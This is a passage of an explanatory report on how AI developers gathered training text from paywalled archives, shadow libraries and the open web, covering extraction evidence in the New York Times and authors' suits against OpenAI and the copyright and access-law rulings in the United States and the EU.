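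This makes extraction least useful for text that paywalls and reading rooms protect. A bestseller has been quoted and copied all over the web, while a report in a local newspaper's subscriber archive may exist in only one place. A developer could train on the whole archive and an extraction test might still find nothing. When a test succeeds, it shows that the words were in the training corpus but not which copy the developer used. A few sentences of a paywalled article could have come from a blog that quoted them.

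Chatbots are also harder to test than the models Cooper and colleagues used. Companies train them to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and a filter may block a copied passage before the user sees it.

### What OpenAI says it trained on

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its main investor at the time, Microsoft, in December 2023. Its evidence included Exhibit J, a set of GPT-4 outputs that reproduced a hundred of the newspaper's articles. The newspaper later told the court that it had to build the exhibit because OpenAI would not say which works it had used. Exhibit J is an extraction test, so it is good evidence that those hundred articles were in GPT-4's training data in some form. The newspaper's claim that there were "likely millions more" is an inference.

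OpenAI responded in January 2024 that word-for-word copying was a "rare bug" (Metz, 2024, *OpenAI accuses New York Times of 'not telling the full story'*). In March 2026, it asked the court for the prompts behind the exhibit (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit*).

By then the case had moved on to the companies' own records. On 4 September 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers each asked Judge Sidney Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on questions where the important facts are not in dispute. The briefs are advocacy, and much of the evidence behind them is still secret. But a company's admissions in its own brief are fairly strong evidence, because it has little reason to make them unless they are true.

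OpenAI admits that it trained on news articles. It says it wanted a broad mixture of text rather than news in particular, and that it used a filtered version of Common Crawl's archive and new datasets it built from many other websites. Both included news articles. OpenAI does not say how many in the public version of its brief. PPC Land (2026) reports that the publishers allege there were 10.8 million.

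According to OpenAI, more than 95% of the articles the Times is suing over appeared before OpenAI was founded in 2015, and two-thirds appeared before 1981. OpenAI argues that a chatbot's use of such old articles cannot hurt demand for today's news. The dates also mean that the case is largely about a digitised newspaper archive, since the pre-1981 articles were published before the web existed.

In its October reply, OpenAI said that it did not bypass paywalls and that it used a blocklist to filter out the publishers' domains, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks copyright cases. OpenAI also denied fine-tuning GPT-3 on the New York Times Annotated Corpus, a large set of articles that the newspaper had released for research.

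Even if all these statements are true, the models could still have trained on subscriber articles. Common Crawl's archive contains articles from behind soft paywalls, so a developer who uses it does not have to bypass a paywall to get them. A blocklist removes a newspaper's own pages but leaves copies on other sites. Any articles OpenAI collected before it started using the list could also have gone into earlier models.

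The publishers say OpenAI could have settled such questions long ago. In July 2026, filing jointly as News Plaintiffs (2026), they asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly misrepresenting its ability to search its training datasets. The New York Times (2026), reporting on its own case, quotes a lawyer for the *Daily News* who said OpenAI had done this for two years. If a developer can search its own training data for a newspaper's articles, the results would be far better evidence than any test of the finished model.

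### The paywall exchange and the internal memos

On 17 September 2026, the court released a less heavily redacted version of the publishers' memorandum, which quotes messages between employees. In one exchange, an employee told OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, about "a hack to get around nytimes paywall", and Brockman replied "ah nice" (quoted in Parekh, 2026, *New revelations in human & AI 'Fair Use' data tug of war*).

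The exchange is evidence that someone at OpenAI knew a way past the paywall and that its president did not object in that reply. It does not establish that anyone used the method to collect training data, since the person could have just wanted to read one article. To prove that someone did, the publishers would need something like collection code or download records. OpenAI denies that it bypassed paywalls.

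*Paywall violation 'eviscerates' fair use defense* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reports that, in another message, Brockman described OpenAI's models as "particularly good at predicting text of news articles". This is consistent with a training corpus that contained a lot of news, which OpenAI does not deny, but it does not show whether the news came from behind a paywall.

The memos that got the most attention are mainly about AI's effect on publishers. Nick Turley, who leads ChatGPT, wrote in 2023 that publishers faced an "existential threat". At Microsoft, Brent Hecht, a director of applied science, called the copying "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions", as Katz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an 'Existential Threat'*. Microsoft says Hecht's memos do not represent the company's views, according to Parekh. It says he is a research academic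 who also works at Northwestern University, that he was not a decision maker, and that it employed him "to present divergent and asymmetric perspectives".

That description seems fair. Hecht's memo gives his opinion on the ethics and economic effects of the copying, and it doesn't add to what is known about which articles the companies copied. It does make it harder for Microsoft to argue that nobody had raised the problem.

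The memorandum's most concrete numbers are about live answers rather than training. Davies and Guaglione report that Microsoft recorded click-through rates to the Times and *Daily News* sites that were 83 to 93% lower in its Copilot chatbot than in ordinary Bing search. OpenAI's economist, Avi Goldfarb, studied individual users and found that adopting ChatGPT did not reduce their visits to the publishers' sites. Both findings could be right, since they cover different products, and people may rarely click a chatbot's links but still visit the newspapers they already read.

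### Counting copied passages

Both sides searched ChatGPT conversations for passages copied from the works in dispute, and each side's experts also tried to force the models to reproduce them. The figures in the table come from OpenAI's two briefs, which include its account of what the other side's experts found.

| Test | Run by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million conversations, searched for news articles | OpenAI's expert | 24 copied passages |
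| Conversations searched for each publisher's own articles | Publishers' experts | Rates from 0.000002% to 0.00011% |
| 20 million conversations, searched for 212 books | OpenAI's expert | 14 copied passages, the longest 122 words |
| 108 million conversations, searched for the books | Authors' side | 31 copied passages |
| Over 250 million prompts designed to force out articles | Publishers' experts | Some text from under 2.6% of the articles |
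| Over 5.3 million prompts designed to force out books | Authors' expert | Longest passage 1,899 words, from *A Game of Thrones* |

The two sides nearly agree on how often copied passages appear in ordinary conversations. The publishers' separate rates add up to about 0.00014%, or 28 passages in 20 million conversations, and OpenAI's expert found 24. At either rate, a billion conversations would contain between 1,000 and 1,500 copied passages.

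Conversations from before OpenAI introduced a filter against copied text might contain more of it. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million output logs from that period. The authors' 108 million logs are probably these 88 million plus the original 20 million, since the numbers match. If so, the unfiltered logs did not contain many copied passages from the books either.

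These counts are a poor guide to what OpenAI trained on, because they measure how often users received copied text. A model trained on every article the Times ever published could still score close to zero. Few people ask a chatbot to reproduce a 1976 news story, and OpenAI says it takes several steps to keep memorised text from reaching users. It removes repeated passages before training, trains the models to refuse requests for copyrighted content, and checks outputs against an index of sequences that the models were more likely to repeat in its tests.

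The forced tests are closer to the extraction research, and their percentages may make the results look smaller than they are. If the publishers' test included all 10.8 million articles, 2.6% would be about 280,000 articles. That is an upper limit, because the test covered only some of the publishers. The experts extracted, on average, less than 4.4% of each article that yielded text.

OpenAI's expert used more than 9,400 prompts to try to extract 19 articles and recovered on average 2.3% of their text. In a separate study, more than 68,000 answers to prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles contained no copied passages. Safeguards probably explain some of these low results. The publishers' experts used non-public models and settings that ChatGPT users do not have, conditions OpenAI calls extreme. But those conditions are better for testing what a model has memorised.

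Cooper and colleagues got a complete Harry Potter book from Llama 3.1 70B, far more than anything on this list. OpenAI's models may have memorised less, perhaps because OpenAI removed repeated text from the training data. The difference could also come from the testing, since Cooper and colleagues had the full model on their own computers and did not have to get past any refusals.

### Did the models need the news?

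In their October brief, the publishers also argue that the defendants' own experts admit the models did not need news content to generalise, meaning to handle text they had not trained on. The publishers conclude that OpenAI had no good reason to copy the articles. This is the publishers' description of the experts' views, as summarised in PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026).

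If the experts did say this, their view agrees with the training experiments on small models. OpenAI would then have to explain why it kept text that it could have done without, and the publishers would have to explain why that text would be worth much in a licensing deal. One answer, suggested by Brockman's message, is that news may add little to a model's general ability but a lot to its ability to write and summarise news, which is what publishers worry about.

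The judge had not ruled on any of this when the two sides filed their October briefs. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) describes a trial as possible.

### Shadow libraries

Shadow libraries offer complete, clean digital copies of millions of books, most of which a crawler could not otherwise get because they exist only in print or as e-books for sale. Lawsuits have established that at least three leading developers downloaded books from these libraries.

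OpenAI acknowledges that it used collections of books from LibGen to train GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-3.5 in late 2021. Authors suing the company allege in Class Plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) that employees first downloaded books from LibGen in October and November 2018, and that employees later downloaded more. The first downloads came a few months after OpenAI released GPT-1, which had trained on only 7,000 books. The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI called the collections "Libgen1" and "Libgen2" internally and changed the names to "Books1" and "Books2" in the paper that introduced GPT-3.

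The authors say OpenAI downloaded "millions" of books, but the exact counts are blacked out in the public version. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, lists 12 billion tokens for Books1 and 55 billion for Books2, which is roughly 500,000 books at 100,000 words each. OpenAI could have downloaded far more, since it may not have used everything in GPT-3 and many of the files were probably duplicates.

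OpenAI deleted its two collections of LibGen files in the summer of 2022. The writers suing the company say it deleted them because of legal concerns, and that it has deleted no other training collections. In October 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over internal messages about the deletion, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). The deletion is one reason outsiders have to rely so much on emails and old file records to find out what the collections contained.

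In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), Judge William Alsup wrote, relying on the company's own records, that Anthropic had downloaded 196,640 books from Books3 in early 2021, at least five million copies from LibGen that June, and at least two million from another shadow library in 2022. These figures count copies rather than titles. Anthropic did not train on all of them, but kept them as a general library and chose different subsets for different models.

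Meta's 2023 paper on the first Llama model listed Books3 among the training sources. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (June 2025), Judge Vince Chhabria described how the company later downloaded books from LibGen and from Anna's Archive, a site that combines several shadow libraries. The authors who sued alleged, citing internal emails, that Meta had downloaded at least 81.7 terabytes through Anna's Archive.

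The reasons were partly money and partly time. Judge Alsup quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog". Buying five million books at an illustrative $10 each would have cost $50 million, about 40% of the $124 million Anthropic had raised by mid-2021, and the company would then have had to scan them.

Meta first tried to get licences. According to Judge Chhabria, its staff discussed spending up to $100 million, but found that authors, not publishers, often held the rights to license books for AI training. Meta gave up on licences in the spring of 2023, after the question went to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The authors' lawyers also made public an internal message in which an employee warned that licensing even one book would weaken the company's fair use defence. This was one employee's view, but the worry makes sense,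 because a company that pays for some books finds it harder to argue that there is no market for licensing the others.

The public record on OpenAI's motive comes only from its opponents. The Class Plaintiffs argue that OpenAI downloaded the books to avoid paying for copies it knew it could buy, and that OpenAI and Microsoft later licensed some books.

Anthropic eventually took the slower route of buying books. In 2024, it hired a former manager of Google's book-scanning project, bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. A developer with enough money can therefore build a large collection of modern books without a shadow library. This method does not work for newspapers on microfilm or journals sold only by subscription, because they are not sold in bulk.

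## Court rulings in the United States: which barriers the law enforces

Anthropic downloaded millions of books from shadow libraries and later bought millions more in print. In 2025, a federal judge held that it could train on books without permission, but that this did not excuse building a library of pirated copies.

Several areas of American law determine whether a developer may get past a barrier, and a developer can win under one and lose under another. Copyright law covers copying the text, whether or not a barrier protected it. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act covers breaking technical locks, and contract and computer-access law cover the use of accounts.

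### Fair use and where the copy came from

Anyone who copies a protected work without permission infringes copyright unless an exception applies. AI developers rely on fair use, for which the Copyright Act lists four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
- the nature of the work, since factual writing gets less protection than fiction
- how much of the work the user copied
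- the effect on the market for the work, or on its value

Judges weigh the fair use factors together, case by case. They view a "transformative" use, which serves a new purpose or adds something new, more favorably than one that replaces the original.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use because it was highly transformative. He noted that the authors had not claimed that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, gave users copies of their books. Scanning printed books was also fair use, because Anthropic had bought each book, destroyed the paper copy and kept one digital replacement for internal use. But fair use did not cover the books that the company downloaded from shadow libraries and kept. Alsup doubted that any developer could justify downloading a book from a pirate site when it could have bought a copy.

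This doubt could matter for paywalled text, since newspapers and journals also sell access. A court might still treat a publisher's own server differently from a pirate site, particularly if the server sent the article to anyone who requested it.

Copyright owners can choose statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. In September 2025, Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works. At trial, statutory damages for the same works could have ranged from $360 million to $72 billion. The court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026). The settlement covers only past conduct and is not a precedent, but other developers can now compare its price per work with the cost of buying books.

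The settlement covered far fewer works than the roughly seven million copies Anthropic had downloaded, partly because many files were duplicates and partly because it included only books whose owners had registered the copyright in time. Registration also matters for web text, because an owner who registers late cannot claim statutory damages and has to prove an actual loss or show that the infringer profited. Few bloggers or forum users register their posts, so a developer who copies them faces little legal risk in practice, even if the copying is not fair use.

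Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in the same district and also found fair use. Unlike Alsup, he treated the downloads from shadow libraries as part of the transformative use, rather than judging them separately, because Meta had downloaded the books to train its models. He left open a claim that Meta had shared pirated books with others while downloading them.

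Chhabria was more worried than Alsup about harm to the market. He considered three ways training might harm authors. First, a model might reproduce their books, but Meta's would not produce more than 50 words from any of them. Second, authors might lose licence fees, but he thought this argument was circular, because every fair use costs the owner a fee for that use. Third, a model might flood the market with competing books, which he called market dilution. He thought this argument could often defeat fair use, but the 13 authors had offered almost no evidence for it. He wrote that his ruling meant only that these authors had argued their case badly, not that Meta's training was lawful.

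Neither decision binds other judges. The settlement also ended the *Bartz* case before an appeals court could choose between Alsup's and Chhabria's views of pirated copies.

### A subscription database that would not license a rival

In September 2026, a case about a subscription database led to the first American appeals court ruling on AI training. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, which sells access to court decisions and headnotes, its editors' short summaries of the legal points in each decision. ROSS Intelligence, a startup, wanted to build an AI search engine for the same customers. The ABA Journal reported that Thomson Reuters refused to license its content to ROSS because ROSS was a competitor.

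ROSS instead hired a company, LegalEase, to write about 25,000 training memos. Each memo asked a legal question and offered four to six passages from court decisions, graded by how well they answered it. The writers based thousands of the questions on Westlaw headnotes and often chose the passage Westlaw had linked to the headnote as the best answer.

The Third Circuit appeals court held that 2,243 of these headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use of them was not fair use. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She upheld Judge Stephanos Bibas's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which had reversed his own earlier view of the case.

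*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Markus Brinsa, 2026) summarises the court's reasoning on each factor. On the first, ROSS argued that it had used the headnotes only inside its training process and never showed them to customers. The court found the use "minimally transformative, at best" because Westlaw and ROSS both used the headnotes to help people find relevant law. The second factor slightly favoured ROSS because headnotes are mostly factual. On the third, ROSS pointed out that it had taken less than 0.1% of Westlaw's headnotes, but the court asked whether ROSS needed any, since it already had about ten million court decisions that nobody owns. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote. The fourth factor went against ROSS because it was building a substitute for Westlaw.

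According to Brinsa, a footnote in the ruling describes ROSS trying to get past Westlaw's paywall with the login of a law firm that had invested in ROSS, after learning that this broke Westlaw's terms. One employee asked about an account while posing as a solo lawyer, and another used a student account without disclosing their employer. The court said this conduct counted against ROSS to the extent that good faith still matters in fair use.

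The ruling is good evidence that the owner of a subscription database can use copyright to enforce a refusal to license a competitor. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, because ROSS's program only returned passages from court decisions and wrote no text of its own. The Third Circuit "went out of its way" to say that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Lawyers quoted there expect other parties to test the reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately.

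In summarizing its holding, the appeals court relied on two points: ROSS meant to compete directly with Westlaw, and it used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. Those points are narrower than Bibas's 2025 opinion, which had counted harm to a potential market for training data. Some accounts overstate the ruling, including Mills, which reports that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market for the data exists or is emerging.

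The ruling binds only federal courts in the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, so judges in New York and California can rule differently. It may also change, because ROSS has urged all the circuit's judges to reconsider it, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question" (Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*).

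### Why robots.txt is not a lock

Section 1201 makes it illegal to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Under the statute, a measure controls access if a person normally needs some information, process or treatment, applied with the owner's authority, to reach the work. A password is one example. Circumventing a measure means unscrambling, decrypting, bypassing or disabling it without the owner's permission. Damages run from $200 to $2,500 for each act, and courts have generally not required the owner to have registered the copyright.

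A developer can violate section 1201 even if its later use of the text is fair use. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that an owner can win a section 1201 claim without proving copyright infringement. Publishers therefore have good reason to argue that section 1201 protects their barriers.

Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, Mashable, IGN and more than 40 other publications, made this argument about robots.txt. It usually publishes its articles without a paywall. It alleged that OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, had copied them even though the sites' robots.txt files disallowed it. In December 2025, Judge Sidney Stein dismissed the claim in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* for two reasons.

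Stein's main reason was that a robots.txt file does not control access. He compared it to a "keep off the grass" sign. A crawler needs no password or special process to fetch a disallowed page, because the server sends the page to any program that requests it. He also held that OpenAI had at most disregarded an instruction, which is not circumvention. Circumventing a lock requires doing something to disable it, such as decrypting a file or hacking into a computer.

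Ziff Davis sought to amend its complaint with more detail, alleging that OpenAI had first programmed GPTBot to obey robots.txt and then reconfigured it after employees found that obeying hindered their work. Three days after the first decision, the court refused the amendment as futile, according to the Canadian copyright lawyer Barry Sookman. The court reasoned that a robots.txt file stops a crawler only if the crawler's operator decides to obey it, and that it does not become a barrier because reputable operators do.

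This is one district judge's view, and it might not apply where another service enforces a robots.txt file. In 2007, a Pennsylvania judge found that such a file did control access to old copies of a website, because the Wayback Machine obeyed the file and withheld them. Stein distinguished that case on its unusual facts. If an intermediary such as Cloudflare blocks a crawler because of the owner's stated preference, a court would have to consider the block as well as the file.

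Stein's ruling did not affect Ziff Davis's copyright claim over training, so a developer who ignores robots.txt still needs a fair use defence. His reasoning seems to cover the shared training opt-out that OpenAI and other companies promised to honour this autumn, because that is also a robots.txt rule.

### Paywalls, bot checks and search results

A hard paywall fits the definition in section 1201 much better, because a reader needs valid login details to get the article. Whether a developer has circumvented it depends on how the developer got in. Breaking the login system or forging a subscriber's credentials would be close to the hacking that Stein described. Judges have disagreed about whether using a real password without permission counts. In *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004), a New York judge held that it was not circumvention, because the password worked as the owner intended. In *Actuate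 v. IBM* (2010), a California judge let such a claim proceed.

A section 1201 claim against an ordinary crawler looks weak for a soft paywall. A crawler that runs no scripts on any site reads what the server sent and disables nothing. Courts have also doubted that a measure controls access if it leaves another way in. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), a federal appeals court reasoned that a lock on the back door does not control access to a house whose front door has no lock.

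Publishers can reasonably answer that a barrier does not have to be strong to have legal protection. In the first major case about copying DVDs, in 2000, a New York judge rejected the argument that weak encryption left the discs legally unprotected. A developer who builds a tool to remove a paywall script is also deliberately getting past the paywall, unlike one whose general crawler never runs scripts. The "hack" that an OpenAI employee mentioned to the company's president could be either kind of tool, depending on how it worked.

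Section 1201 also bans offering tools designed mainly for circumvention. In their case against OpenAI, the news publishers list custom chatbots that other people built on the company's platform, including ones named "Bypass Paywall" and "Remove Paywall", according to PPC Land.

Breaching a paywall may also weaken a developer's fair use defence. Davies and Guaglione's headline quotes the view that it "eviscerates" the defence, and Alsup's treatment of pirated books gives this view some support. In *Harper & Row v. Nation* (1985), the Supreme Court counted a magazine's knowing use of a stolen manuscript against it. But in *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Court was sceptical that bad faith has any role in fair use. American law has no explicit rule that a copier must have had lawful access to the work.

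Servers can also check whether a visitor is human. In *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), a California judge found that a CAPTCHA, a test that asks visitors to identify distorted letters, was probably an access control under section 1201. Companies have since applied this idea to search results:

- In October 2025, Reddit sued Perplexity and three data-collection companies, including SerpApi, for allegedly evading Google's bot checks to copy Reddit posts. As a test, Reddit had published a post that only Google's crawler could reach, and said that the text appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours.
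- In December 2025, Google sued SerpApi itself over the same checks.

These claims require that the measure control access to copyrighted works with the owner's authority. That requirement is awkward here because Google does not own most of the text in its results and Reddit does not own its users' posts. Google's bot checks protect its servers and advertising as well as the text. If the claims succeed, a developer could not safely collect blocked text from a search engine that is allowed to index it.

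YouTube cases raise a similar question, because anyone can watch the videos for free but the site makes them hard to download. In *Yout v. RIAA* (2022), a Connecticut judge found that YouTube's system for disguising the location of its video files could be an access control. In *Cordova v. Huneault* (2026), a magistrate judge in California let a section 1201 claim go ahead against a YouTuber accused of downloading another channel's publicly viewable videos. Record companies have made the same argument against Suno, the maker of an AI music generator, over songs they say it copied from YouTube.

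Rulings like *Cordova* help publishers with soft paywalls because a measure can apparently control access to the underlying file even when anyone can see the content on screen. But soft paywalls differ in that the server sends the article as undisguised plain text. Mills reports that Canadian news publishers included circumvention claims when they sued Anthropic in October 2026. The case could produce a direct ruling on news paywalls.

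### Accounts, contracts and computer access

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, forbids people to access a computer "without authorization". In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, LinkedIn sent a legal demand to hiQ, a small data company, and blocked its requests, then used the CFAA to try to stop it from copying public profiles. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit held that hiQ had probably not broken the law, because visitors don't need authorization to access a website that anyone can read without a password.

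hiQ still lost in the end. Later that year, the trial judge found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly by having workers view profiles through fake accounts. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

*Meta v. Bright Data* (January 2024) shows why it matters whether a scraper logs in. Judge Edward Chen ruled that the terms of Facebook and Instagram did not prohibit scraping public pages while logged out. Bright Data, which sells scraped data and scraping tools, had accounts, but Meta had no evidence that the company had used them for scraping. Meta dropped the case soon afterwards.

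In *X v. Bright Data* (May 2024), Judge Alsup held that copyright law overrode X's attempt to ban the copying of public posts. Users own the copyright in their posts, and X has only a licence to show them. Alsup reasoned that if X could use its terms to stop others from copying the posts, it would be running a private copyright system. The Second Circuit in New York reached a similar result in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), rejecting a contract claim by a lyrics website that did not own the lyrics it accused Google of copying.

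A login wall gives the platform a much stronger legal position. Anyone who opens an account has to accept the terms, so a court has a clear agreement to enforce. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit also held that a company violated the CFAA by continuing to enter Facebook through users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop.

Damages for breach of contract usually depend on what the platform lost, which can be hard to prove. X has tried to solve this by setting damages in its terms at $15,000 for every million posts that someone accesses beyond the first million in a day. Reddit also relied on its user agreement when it sued Anthropic in 2025. Reddit does not own the posts, so it probably could not have sued for copying them.

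A developer who subscribes to a newspaper and downloads its archive is probably not hacking, because a paying subscriber has permission to access it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not violate the CFAA by misusing information they are entitled to look up. The newspaper's main claims would be for copyright infringement and breach of its subscription terms. A CFAA claim would be more plausible if the developer used someone else's login, as ROSS tried to do.

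Licences attached to datasets can also limit training. PPC Land reports that OpenAI obtained the New York Times Annotated Corpus from the Linguistic Data Consortium, a university group that distributes text for research. The corpus contains more than 1.8 million articles from 1987 to 2007, and its licence allowed only non-commercial education, research and technology development in linguistics. OpenAI denies fine-tuning GPT-3 on it. A company that obtained a dataset lawfully may still not be allowed to use it for a commercial product.

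Contract matters most where copyright has expired. Section 1201 protects only copyrighted works, and American courts do not usually recognise a new copyright in a faithful scan of an old page. A company that sells access to newspapers from 1850 would therefore have to rely on its contract terms and its login system. If a subscriber leaked the files, the company could sue the subscriber, but it would have little claim against a developer who later found them on an open website.

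### The arguments in the Times case

The largest pending case over news archives combines suits by the Times, Ziff Davis, the Center for Investigative Reporting, The Intercept, and the publishers of the *Daily News* and seven other newspapers. Both sides' requests for summary judgment are before Judge Stein.

OpenAI argues that training is transformative, that copyright does not protect the facts in news reports, and that ChatGPT does not replace the newspapers. It relies on *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. According to PPC Land, it also points out that the Times' revenue has grown and that many of the articles, such as sports results from 1941 and a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics, contain little creative writing.

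The publishers reply that the companies copied their articles to build commercial substitutes. They say *Bartz* and *Kadrey* don't apply because the authors in those cases did not show that the models' output competed with their books. They also want Stein to follow the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit rather than trial judges in California, Axios reports.

The publishers also use Chhabria's market dilution theory, which is perhaps more convincing for news than for novels. They calculate that OpenAI's software could write a million 500-word articles for about $6,800, and they cite Prism News, a company that runs 200 AI-generated publications with four employees. This is evidence that dilution is possible, but the publishers still have to show that they are losing readers or income because of it, and much of their evidence on this is secret.

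Whether statutory damages are counted per article or per newspaper issue could matter as much as fair use. The publishers want them counted per article. The Times alone is suing over 6,030,928 articles published between 1928 and 2024. At the $750 minimum, damages would be about $4.5 billion if the court found that OpenAI had infringed them all. If each daily issue counted as one work, the total for about 35,000 issues would be about $27 million.

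OpenAI's implied-licence argument concerns live retrieval, not training. In March 2023, the company announced that ChatGPT could browse the web and explained how to block its browsing robot through robots.txt. Times employees discussed the announcement on 1 April, but the newspaper did not fully block the robot until April 2024. OpenAI argues that a publisher gave permission for copies made in the meantime if it knew how to refuse and didn't. OpenAI relies on *Field v. Google* (2006), in which a Nevada judge rejected a claim by a man whose web pages Google had stored.

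The publishers deny that any implied licence exists, according to PayAuthors. The facts of *Field* differ from theirs in an important way. Blake Field knew how to keep Google from storing his pages and deliberately left them open so that he could sue. The Times was already charging readers for access, which is hard to reconcile with giving OpenAI a free licence. Stein has also described robots.txt as a mere request, and it would be odd if not making that request had more legal effect than making it. OpenAI's better argument is that websites have relied on this custom for decades, and that a company can reasonably treat silence as consent when it has told owners how to object.

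*Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* (Richer, 2026) reports that the Justice Department filed a brief on 1 September 2026 supporting OpenAI. The brief, which doesn't bind the judge, appears in The Intercept's *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). The department argues that training is highly transformative, and that compulsory payment would leave the market to the few companies that could afford it, while mostly benefiting old media companies with large archives. It also calls Chhabria's reasoning on market harm "deeply flawed", according to IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026).

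The department addresses only copying at the training stage and acknowledges that acquiring the text may raise separate legal questions. It adds in a footnote that publishers could still sell developers access to paywalled and real-time content even if training is fair use. If courts adopt that position, publishers could charge for access but not for training, so the legal protection of paywalls would matter more than it does now.

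The publishers also accuse OpenAI of illegally removing copyright notices when it cleaned the articles. OpenAI says its software extracts readable text from web pages and drops the notices only as a side effect. Nearly all developers clean web text in a similar way, so a ruling against OpenAI would affect many of them. In December 2025, Stein let Ziff Davis proceed with a related claim that OpenAI had distributed copies without the notices.

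According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, Stein dismissed more of the publishers' claims in August. In October, the publishers withdrew a study after the court granted OpenAI's motion alleging that their lawyers had not disclosed paying for it. But the publishers' main copyright claims remain.

*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Stein had still not ruled on summary judgment in early November. Just before that, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief supporting neither side. It argues that training was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. Stein could split the case the same way. Axios expects a decision in the coming months on whether some or all of the case should go to trial next year.

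### Legal risk at each barrier

The table lists the main claims a developer would face in the United States. The risk ratings are estimates based on these rulings, several of which come from single trial judges. In every row, training on text still in copyright would also require a fair use defence.

| How the developer gets the text | Main claims beyond training itself | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Buys printed books and scans them | Copyright, for the scanning | Low, following *Bartz* |
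| Downloads books from a shadow library | Copyright, for the download | High, though *Kadrey* went the other way |
| Crawls an open page that robots.txt disallows | Section 1201 | Low, following Ziff Davis |
| Reads an article that a soft paywall failed to hide | Section 1201, breach of terms | Low to moderate, untested for news |
| Evades a bot check, server block or geoblock | Section 1201, computer access | Moderate and unsettled |
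| Scrapes a platform while logged out | Breach of terms | Low, following the Bright Data cases |
| Scrapes a platform through accounts | Breach of terms, computer access | High, especially after a warning |
| Downloads an archive through its own subscription | Breach of terms | Moderate to high |
| Gets past a hard paywall with a borrowed or forged login | Computer access, section 1201, breach of terms | High |
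| Copies expired-copyright text from a paid database | Breach of terms, and computer access if the login is not its own | Moderate |

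## Exceptions in Europe, Britain and Asia: the right to mine and the condition of lawful access

American judges decide fair use case by case, after the copying has happened. In most other countries, a statute lists the kinds of copying that need no permission. Several of these lists now include text and data mining, which means copying works so that software can analyse them.

A mining exception removes the copyright owner's power to forbid the copying, but it does not oblige a newspaper to sell subscriptions, supply its archive in bulk or turn off its paywall. Most mining exceptions also require lawful access, meaning that the person copying was already entitled to read the work. They therefore help much more with the open web than with locked archives.

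### Europe's two exceptions

The EU's exceptions are in a 2019 copyright directive, which each member state had to write into its own law. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's highest court, quotes the directive's definition of mining: any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations.

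Article 3 of the directive allows research organisations, such as universities, and publicly accessible libraries, museums and archives to copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. They may keep the copies, stored securely, to check their results. Owners cannot opt out. To qualify, a research organisation must be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. A company with decisive influence over the organisation must not get preferential access to the results.

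The scope of Article 3 is not entirely clear. *Mission without definition no more*, on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, points out that EU law has given scientific research special treatment since 1992 but contains little formal definition of it. It is unclear, for example, whether a university lab that trains a chatbot with a company's money would qualify.

Article 4 applies to everyone else, including companies that sell what they build. It covers "lawfully accessible" works unless the owner has "expressly reserved" the right to mine them "in an appropriate manner". Gauci discusses this wording in *AI and the redefinition of law in code*. For text on the public web, the directive gives machine-readable means as an example of an appropriate manner.

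This gives robots.txt a legal effect in Europe that it lacks in the United States. A developer who ignores a valid reservation cannot rely on the exception and needs permission.

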